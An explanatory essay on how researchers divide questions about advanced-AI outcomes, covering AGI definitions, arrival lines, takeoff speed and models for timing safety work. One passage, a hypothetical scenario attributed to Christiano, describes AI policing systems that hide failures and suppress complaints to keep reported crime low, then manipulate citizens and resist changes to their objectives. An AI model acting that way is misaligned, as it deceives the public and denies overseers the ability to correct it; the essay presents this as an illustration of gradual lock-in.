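# Ways of dividing research on the outcomes of advanced AI

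## What research on AI outcomes asks, and why it is divided

Research on the outcomes of advanced AI covers where artificial intelligence may lead in the long run and what people can do now to make good results more likely. Some of its questions are technical, such as how fast AI systems could improve once they do AI research themselves. Others are political, such as whether one company or state could end up in control, or ethical, such as what a good future with advanced AI would look like. Researchers often call the wider field macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may shape the long-term future.

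Probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on the AI side of macrostrategy, according to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Much of the early work came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute, which closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years. Newer groups, policy institutes and AI companies have also taken up the subject. One of the newer groups is Forethought, whose founders include the philosopher Will MacAskill. *Forethought*, the post that announced it, says the group aims to help the world avoid catastrophe and to help it reach "a really great future".

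### Basic terms

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Researchers disagree about which people to compare it with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, require AGI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, instead define AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and give AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent.

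*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects all such comparisons. People differ in education, culture and the tools they can use, so "the level of a human" has no fixed meaning, and human skill is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This seems right as a point about formal definitions. Genewein and colleagues partly concede it, noting that better tools and textbooks keep raising what people can do, and they base their own standard on people today. They also treat intelligence as a continuum, on which the exact threshold matters little as long as AGI and superintelligence are far apart.

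It matters much more for dates. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116, 69 years later, for the similar-sounding "full automation of labor".

Superintelligence is AI more capable than large organisations of people across most cognitive work. A program that excels at only one task, as AlphaGo did at the board game Go, does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology so that the experts cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

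Advanced AI means human-level AI and anything beyond it. Current systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force, but Genewein and colleagues still consider them short of AGI because their abilities are not general enough.

Much of the research aims to reduce existential risk, a term that Bostrom introduced in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the main definitions. In 2012, Bostrom defined an existential risk as anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include more than extinction. A Future of Humanity Institute note gives the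 example of a totalitarian regime that permanently takes over the world. On Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe happens when the regime arises, even if nobody has died. Work that lowers the chance of extinction may therefore not reduce other existential risks.

A research agenda is a structured list of questions, with reasons for working on them. Allan Dafoe's 2018 agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute, *AI Governance*, is a well-known example. Dafoe wrote it to orient newcomers to problems that might be important, and tried to include every question that could prove pivotal.

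### Why the subject is hard to take whole

There are many such questions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list ten "grand challenges" that very fast AI progress could bring. They include AI takeover, new destructive technologies, the governance of space, the treatment of digital minds and, as the tenth, "unknown unknowns".

The questions also depend on one another. *Some questions that I have about AI and the overall strategic situation*, a list from the web forum LessWrong, explains why the writer wants each answer. The first question is whether AI that automates AI research will quickly produce superintelligence. If it will not, the writer would no longer expect any one company or AI system to gain a substantial lead over the others, and would worry less about a sudden seizure of power and more about people gradually losing influence.

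Forecasting rules out few possible outcomes. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three trends: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, which over ten years gives a ten-billion-fold increase (10<sup>10</sup>). If the true rate were 5, half their estimate, the increase would be about ten-million-fold (5<sup>10</sup>), a thousand times smaller. Nobody knows exactly how much ability each unit of compute adds, either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

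### From a list to three areas

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), an early list of 25 questions about AI strategy posted on LessWrong, shows what happens without a structure. The questions are, by Muehlhauser's own account, in no particular order. Question 4 is how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, question 14 is how hard it would be to create "Friendly AI" (advanced AI that is safe and good for people), and question 18 is how to recruit talent. Questions 7 and 9, on which interventions to prioritise and how donors can buy the most risk reduction for their money, are nearly the same. Answering either well requires a view on several other questions, including how AI compares with other existential risks (question 10) and how abrupt the growth of AI beyond human level would be (question 20). The last two questions are about how to answer strategy questions at all.

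Muehlhauser asked readers to pick the three to five questions that looked easiest to make progress on. That was a reasonable start for a new subject, and anyone can add to a flat list without first deciding where the addition belongs. But a flat list doesn't show researchers which questions must be answered before others, or whether a whole kind of question is missing.

Daniel Dewey's *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* (2015) divides research into technical foresight, strategy and system design, based on the kind of question the research tries to answer and how the answer would reduce risk. The control problem is how to understand and manage the danger that a superintelligent system, while pursuing a task, takes resources or causes side effects that people would never have agreed to.

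| Area | Main question | How answers reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical foresight | What properties could superintelligent machines have? | Researchers learn which dangers to plan for, and can explain them to funders and sceptics |
| Strategy | How can society best lower the risk of losing control of such machines? | Researchers in the other two areas learn which of their questions matter most, and people who saw no way to help find one |
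| System design | How can engineers build machines that are reliable, act on human values or stay contained? | Plans that need a particular technical ability become possible, and policymakers learn which options are realistic |

Findings in each area inform the others. Suppose a government wants to allow superintelligent systems only inside sealed facilities. Foresight covers whether such a system could talk its way out, design covers how to build the facility, and strategy covers whether rival governments would accept the same rule. Negotiating over the rule is of little use if engineers cannot build the facility. Dewey thought design work might matter most if superintelligence arrived surprisingly early. In 2015 he considered superintelligence quite unlikely within the next few decades, but Genewein and colleagues now think human-level AI may be possible within a decade, which strengthens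 the case for design work.

Many of Muehlhauser's questions fit the scheme. The abruptness of AI's growth belongs to foresight, the arms race to strategy, and a question about safe ways to copy human brains into computers to design. Question 22, on what kinds of "Oracle AI" there are (systems that only answer questions) and whether any is both safe and feasible, belongs to two areas. The comparison with other existential risks has no place in the scheme, because Dewey limited it to the control problem. Conn (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, reprinted the passage where Dewey sets this limit. Dewey writes there that a difficult economic transition and oppressive governments armed with AI are worth studying but fairly separate from that problem.

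Other groups divide the subject by time. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies how AI will develop, has headings for developments before advanced AI and for society after it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute compiled in 2015, has separate chapters for short-term and long-term priorities. The same four headings (verification, validity, security and control) appear in both chapters, so the division by time splits one body of technical work between them.

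### Dividing questions and dividing futures

Dewey's scheme divides questions into three areas. All three exist at once and need people working on them, and a researcher can choose among them by skill and interest.

Other schemes divide possible futures. Dewey's later talk, *Potential risks from advanced AI*, described two possible worlds. In one, AI that transforms society arrives early and somewhat by surprise, when few people have spent their careers on its long-term effects. In the other, it arrives after a mature professional field has developed. Critch's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. It first separates them by whether anyone intended the killing, then divides the intentional cases by whether the intention lay with states, other institutions, individuals, or the AI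 itself.

Only one future will happen, so the value of research that helps only in some futures must be discounted by their probability. If advanced AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving early, a project that would do 10 units of good in that case and none otherwise has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. Choosing foresight over design requires no such discount, because both kinds of question will exist whichever future happens. An agenda can divide research both by scenario and by type of question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, describes four scenarios for how AI development could go and also catalogues research questions.

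Four divisions come up again and again in this research, and they mix the two kinds.

- Before and after: researchers sort questions by whether they concern the time before advanced AI arrives or the time after it, and they sort futures by whether arrival comes early or late.
- One power or several: a unipolar outcome is a future that one dominant AI system, organisation or state shapes, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several powers hold sway and none can override the rest.
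- Pathway: this is the technical route by which AI reaches or passes human level, for example larger models or AI that automates AI research.
- What will happen and what should happen: descriptive research deals with what is, could be or is likely to be the case, and normative research with what would be good or just, which Dafoe's agenda puts in a cluster of its own under the name "ideal governance".

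### Four tests of a division

A division can be tidy on paper and useless in practice, or the reverse. Four tests help to tell:

1. Do the parts overlap?
2. Do they leave gaps?
3. Does the best action differ between them?
4. Can anyone tell which part they are in?

To try them on a simple case, suppose a doctor divides sore throats into viral infections and strep throat, which is bacterial.

The parts overlap a little. Some people carry strep bacteria without being ill from them. *Strep Throat*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, explains that a carrier who catches a virus can test positive for strep, which makes it hard to know what is causing the sore throat. Overlap is common among AI futures. Genewein and colleagues stress that progress can run along several pathways at the same time. A forecaster could therefore give each of two pathways a 60 percent chance without contradiction,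 because the chances don't have to add up to 100 percent.

The two-part division also leaves gaps. CDC's *Sore Throat Basics* lists allergies and smoking among the causes, and the division covers neither. Antibiotics help with neither, so the gap is harmless for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe them, but a smoker needs advice that the division leaves out. Dividing the causes into "strep" and "not strep" would close the gap, but the second part would then contain very different causes. Critch's first division likewise covers every such catastrophe, since each is either intended or not, but "not intended" includes very different kinds of accidents.

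The division between bacterial and viral infections is most useful for choosing a treatment. Antibiotics treat strep throat but do nothing against a virus, and their side effects can still do harm. A division of AI futures should likewise help people decide what to do. For example, the LessWrong list includes the question of whether powerful AI will come from a single big insight. If that insight let people build such AI on a handful of chips, controlling the chip supply would be almost futile, and governments would need a different plan. A division that would not change anyone's choices may still help organise a textbook, but funders should not use it to decide where research money goes.

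There is no test for the future of AI like the swab that usually shows whether a sore throat is strep, and by the time an outcome is plain it may be too late to act on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners agree in advance on observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners revise scenarios in which advanced AI is still far off. The second is much harder to observe from outside, because the leading AI companies are best placed to measure it, and Sarma and colleagues expect that competition may make them reluctant to share the figures.

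## Before and after advanced AI: where the line falls

The before/after division sorts research by its relation to the arrival of advanced AI. Racing between AI companies usually goes under "before", and the legal rights of digital minds under "after". But a researcher who puts a problem under "after" could mean that the problem arises then, that research on it should happen then, or that it involves AI far more capable than today's.

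These meanings can put the same problem on different sides of the line. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give the example of facial recognition, which is already used to monitor the Uighurs and other minorities in China. Suppose a government uses such a system to keep very complete records of its opponents, and fifty years from now nobody can organise against it. The system uses today's AI, and the research that could prevent the outcome has to happen now, while engineers are still building it. But the worst result, a regime that nobody can remove, comes decades later, quite possibly after advanced AI has arrived.

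Other problems combine the three meanings differently:

| Problem | When it arises | When research on it is useful | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut safety testing in a race to build superintelligence | Before arrival | Before arrival | Advanced |
| Today's surveillance systems keep a regime in power for generations | After arrival | Before arrival | Today's |
| Digital minds need legal rights | After arrival | Before or after | Advanced |

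### What counts as arrival

Researchers also need to define "arrival". Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between stages can be long, as when American factories had been adopting electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they may be describing different stages.

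Three lines are common candidates for arrival.

The most familiar dividing line is human-level performance on all cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues describe a demanding version, in which AI must match or beat the best human professionals at nearly every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

The line can be drawn by AI's effects, at the point where it transforms the whole economy. In 2016 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30 percent a year doubles in under three.

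Full automation of AI research matters because AI that can improve AI without human help might move quickly past the other lines. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines it with a thought experiment. Take the leading AI company and dismiss all its technical staff. If *v* is the company's pace of progress with the staff and *v*<sub>0</sub> its pace without them, then

*r* = *v*<sub>0</sub> / *v*

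is the share of progress that survives. Cotra speaks of full automation when the pace drops by less than 25 percent, so when *r* is above 0.75, and admits that this threshold is fairly arbitrary. An earlier milestone, "adequacy", comes when *r* first rises above zero and machines can just barely make progress alone. In farming *r* is still zero: without people, every plough and combine harvester would stand idle. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

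### The lines and the AI of late 2026

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, in tests before the release, the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices, and took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

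The same model did much worse on ordinary paid work. Anthropic tested it on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that clients had paid for. It did 41.3 percent of them at least as well as a human professional.

Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". The word comes from a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants with access to GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range but substantially worse work on tasks outside it.

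Jagged abilities are a hard case for any line that requires human-level performance on all cognitive work, because the date depends on the weakest ability. For example, an AI system might perform at 3 times human level in mathematics, 1.2 times in programming and 0.4 times in project management. Its average would be about 1.5 times human level, but it would not have crossed the line. By the time its project management reached human level, its other two abilities might be far above it. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity or biology, may come before AGI on any definition. The weak spots may also not last long. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent on it.

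The economic line is easier to judge. No large economy is growing by close to 30 percent a year. This is weak evidence about what will happen next, because firms often spend years reorganising around a new technology before the gains show up in the statistics. A Danish study that Sarma and colleagues cite found minimal effects on the labour market, but its data end in early 2024.

AI research is the hardest to judge, even from inside a company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI models. It takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified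 tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

AI could double a company's pace while the company still depended entirely on its staff, so a doubled pace does not amount to full automation. A tractor similarly multiplies what a farmer can do while *r* stays at zero. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation that puts nearly full automation at the end of 2027, so full automation is still in the future even on this fast forecast.

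Anthropic may already have crossed a lower line, though. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has passed this threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, on either side of the threshold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

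Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Asking the staff is not enough, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster when they were 19 percent slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Models can also cross a line without anyone announcing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but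 finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Line | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at some cognitive work | AI outperforms leading experts on important problems | Crossed, for example in mathematics |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | AI makes progress about twice as fast | Close to the line at Anthropic, on either side of it |
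| Full automation of AI research | The leading company keeps over 75 percent of its pace without technical staff | Not crossed |
| Human level at all cognitive work | AI matches people at every such task | Not crossed |
| Economy-wide transformation | Growth becomes about ten times faster | Not crossed |

With a single line between "before" and "after" advanced AI, a research agenda now has some questions on the wrong side. If the line is human-level performance on all cognitive work, the oversight of AI systems that do AI research falls under "after", although Anthropic needs answers today. Placing the line at the scientific feats of 2026 would mean treating mass unemployment as a present emergency, when there is little sign of it in the economic data.

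A better agenda draws a separate line for each question. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to policy, in which safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects. The choice of line affects decisions. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

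### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the growth of AI from about human level to far beyond it, and its speed determines how far apart the lines fall. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with a slow one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. In his definition of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the 3 percent in the earlier example, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. A five-year takeoff could be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

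Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to serve as the start and end points and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about it would give a low number.

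People who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically. They expect companies to release products at each stage and the rest of the world to notice. People who expect a rapid takeoff reply that once AI does most AI research, each improvement will speed up the next. Years of progress could then happen inside a company in months or weeks, before customers see any of it. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI has fully automated the research.

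METR's findings are mainly evidence against the bottleneck view. Its researchers found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted parts of that analysis too. The findings are much weaker evidence for choosing between gradual and rapid takeoff, because both views predict a stage at which AI roughly doubles the pace of research. The two views differ on what happens next. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent, while fellow forecaster Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent.

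If takeoff is fast enough for all the lines to fall within a few months, it hardly matters which one an agenda uses. In a slow takeoff, the lines fall years apart. Suppose AI fully automates AI research in 2028, matches people at all cognitive work in 2031 and makes the economy grow ten times faster in 2040. The twelve years from 2028 to 2040 then count as "after" by the first line but "before" by the last. During those years, governments can still pass laws and correct mistakes, but powerful AI is already in use. An agenda with only two parts has no natural place for this period.

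The lines can also fall at different times when takeoff is fast, if abilities grow quickly inside companies and spread slowly outside them. Advanced AI would then have arrived for employees while the public still thought of it as a forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that some researchers find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little until the companies decided what to release.

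### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The before/after division resembles an older one between "near-term" and "long-term" issues in AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the older division conflates several distinctions. They show, for instance, that one guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today". The guide defined long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI, so an issue could meet both definitions or neither.

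They propose four dimensions instead:

- Capabilities: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher consider effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Each dimension is a matter of degree. "Near" and "long" can refer to either capabilities or impacts. Certainty and extremity are reasons people choose one kind of work over another.

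Prunkl and Whittlestone think the confusion has done harm. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at the time, which the survey could not settle. The two-way split also encourages researchers to neglect the lasting effects of current systems, such as those in the surveillance case above, and how AI may affect society in five or ten years.

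The before/after division shares some of the faults of the near-term/long-term division. It can also refer to either the date of a problem or the ability of the AI, and it also splits a continuum in two. Its one clear advantage is that it refers to an event rather than a distance in time. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, its effects will be near-term by the calendar and still come after arrival. People may assume that questions about the period after arrival are the speculative ones with the highest stakes, but the definition doesn't require this. Researchers can correct these faults by stating which line they mean and whether it applies to the problem, the research or the AI.

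### Effects that last

Clarke and Whittlestone use "long-term" in yet another sense, to describe impacts that many future generations would feel, say from 100 years after the decision to develop or use some AI technology. AI could have such an impact by changing the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction, by "locking in" some feature of the world for an extremely long time, or by making some other persistent change, such as ending all disease. The term refers to how long the effect lasts, not when it starts. Edison's light bulb changed life quickly, but somebody else would probably have invented one soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether Edison had any lasting effect.

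One of their scenarios, taken from Christiano, shows how an effect can build up across every proposed dividing line. A city hands police work to AI systems trained to reduce reported crime. At first, reported crime falls, policing seems to improve, and the city trains fewer people for police jobs. As the systems become more capable, they keep reported crime falling by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, whatever happens to actual crime. By then, returning to human policing looks unaffordable. Eventually the systems manipulate citizens and resist attempts to change their objectives. The damage begins with fairly ordinary AI and becomes permanent with advanced AI, but there is no specific day when one stage ends and the other begins.

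### What people can do only before arrival

The case for keeping the division is that some actions have a deadline. Rival governments may accept limits on AI while none of them knows who will lead, but refuse once one has a decisive advantage. Clarke and Whittlestone give another example, AI tools that help people reason about ethics. These could have lasting value if they improve people's judgement before anyone makes irreversible decisions, for instance about global institutions or the living conditions of digital people, but might change nothing if the improvement comes later.

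Suppose a foundation can fund one project now and another after advanced AI arrives. A treaty on AI weapons would do 6 units of good, but only if governments sign it before then. A retraining scheme would do 10 units at either time. Funding the treaty first achieves 6 + 10 = 16 units, while funding the retraining scheme first achieves only 10. If the foundation ranked the projects by importance without considering which must happen before advanced AI arrives, it would fund the retraining scheme first and do less good overall.

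Clarke and Whittlestone describe a drawback of acting early, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Society can shape a technology most easily before it spreads, but that is also when its effects are hardest to foresee. A treaty written in 2026, for example, may ban the wrong weapons. Early action is therefore safest where people can revise it later, as with a requirement that companies report how much of their research is done by AI. It is most needed where waiting would permanently rule out an option.

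The deadlines differ, and few fall on the day a company first builds human-level AI. A treaty has to come before one government gains a decisive lead. In the policing scenario, the deadline comes when the city no longer has enough trained officers to take the work back.

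## Planning for early or late arrival

The best use of a year's work depends on how far off these deadlines are, which nobody knows. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, a student who starts a doctorate on AI safety now will finish too late to help. If it arrives in 2045, someone who spends the next two years fixing faults in today's models may have worked on systems that nobody uses by then. Dividing futures by arrival date lets researchers compare the two kinds of work.

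### When a year of work is worth most

In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, on when work to reduce existential risk achieves the most. It gives one reason to wait and four to start early.

- Nearsightedness (a reason to wait): people see distant problems poorly. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.
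- Course setting: a change of direction does more good the sooner it comes. If a movement is training specialists in one particular risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay adds more people with the wrong training.
- Self-improvement: people who take a degree at the start of a career have more years in which to use it.
- Growth: early work can produce more money or more workers later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of later work, until most of the people likely to join had done so.
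- Serial depth: some work has to happen in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought these effects could be large. Early research on specific risks might achieve less than a tenth of what it would later, while early work on growth or direction might achieve ten times as much as it would later. At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. Ord therefore advised people to put more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave more of the research on specific risks for later. The exceptions were studies that would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject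 academic respect.

Ord returned to timing in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which gives some evidence on how well the advice has held up. Nine years earlier there were no large language models, so anyone who designed safeguards for a particular kind of AI in 2014 would probably have picked the wrong kind. AI governance, a field Dafoe was trying to found about ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners. Both facts fit the advice, but Ord chose a successful field as his example, and fields that failed to grow are easier to forget.

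### A model with two arrival dates

Ord's 2014 advice relied heavily on AI being decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what should change if it might come much sooner. The model has two problems. *S* is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI comes within 20 years, so by 2035. *L* is the same problem if it comes in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on *S*, relative to the same work on *L*, is

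*v*(*S*) / *v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*)]

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is the relevance of work done now, adjusted for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total work the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. The final ratio has *L* in the numerator, so the more work the late problem will receive, the better it is to work on the early one.

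The reason is diminishing returns, and the argument for them starts from not knowing how hard the problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* covers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where even the rough scale of the task is unclear. Suppose that making advanced AI safe could take anything from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are six steps, so each tenfold increase in work adds one-sixth to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 takes 90 more, while going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 takes 900,000 more for the same gain.

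The chance of success is then roughly linear in the logarithm of the work, and the value of one extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*r*. In this example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success if the total is 100, and about 0.007 points if the total is 1,000. The exact range of difficulty matters much less. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the comparison changes by a factor of only two, so Cotton-Barratt left this out of the simple version.

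Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion. Each of the other ratios had only five estimates, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Meaning | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*) | Probability of early arrival relative to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*) | Relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
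| *r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*) | Total work, late problem relative to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(*L*) / *h*(*S*) | Work done so far, late problem relative to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these figures, extra work on early arrival would do about three times as much good as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

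This result is sensitive to the estimates used. The conclusion reverses if the resource ratio is below about 3. With the lowest estimate of that ratio, 1.4, the answer is 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 0.46, and work on late arrival becomes about twice as valuable. The answer ranges from 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio to 153 with the highest.

Uncertainty about future resources also matters because the model uses the average of 1/*r*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *r*. Suppose the early problem will receive 100 researcher-years and the late one either 100 or 1,900, with equal chances. The average of 1/100 and 1/1,900 is 1/190, so the ratio is 1.9 and the final answer is 0.63. Using the late problem's average of 1,000 researcher-years would instead give a ratio of 10. A serious chance that support for AI safety will collapse is therefore a reason to work on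 late arrival now. Ord mentions that this could happen if years pass without the predicted upheaval and the public decides that the people who warned of it were wrong.

Cotton-Barratt also warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of a logarithmic curve. If the value of extra work fell only with the square root of the total, the last ratio would be about 3.2 instead of 10, and the two kinds of work would be almost equal in value. Some problems don't fit the curve at all. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. If early arrival leaves time for only 800 units, nobody can finish, and one more unit achieves nothing. People who doubt that anyone can make AI safe within a few years can use this as an argument for trying to delay its arrival.

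### When work attracts more work

In the model so far, work done today has no effect on how much others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more people. If someone raises the total done so far by 1 percent, the total stays 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 10,000, so the benefit of the extra work no longer depends on when people need the solution.

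A unit of work adds a larger percentage to a small field than to a large one, however. If the early problem has received 100 researcher-years so far and the late problem 300, one more year adds 1 percent to the first and a third of a percent to the second. The comparison becomes

*v*(*S*) / *v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*) / *h*(*S*)]

where *h* is the work done so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

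Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and only weakly favoured more work on early arrival. The contrast between the models shows that work on late arrival gets most of its value from the people and money it brings in, so a project aimed at the 2050s is hard to justify if it recruits nobody.

In 2015 there was also a social reason to expect too little work on early arrival. If early AI has a 1 percent chance, a person who prepares for it has a 99 percent chance of seeming, in hindsight, to have wasted twenty years, and few people want to take that risk with their career.

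### What forecasters expect now

More than half of Cotton-Barratt's 20-year window has passed, and forecasters still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

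The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Taken alone, these dates favour work that matures slowly, because a research field or institution founded in 2026 would probably have more than twenty years to grow.

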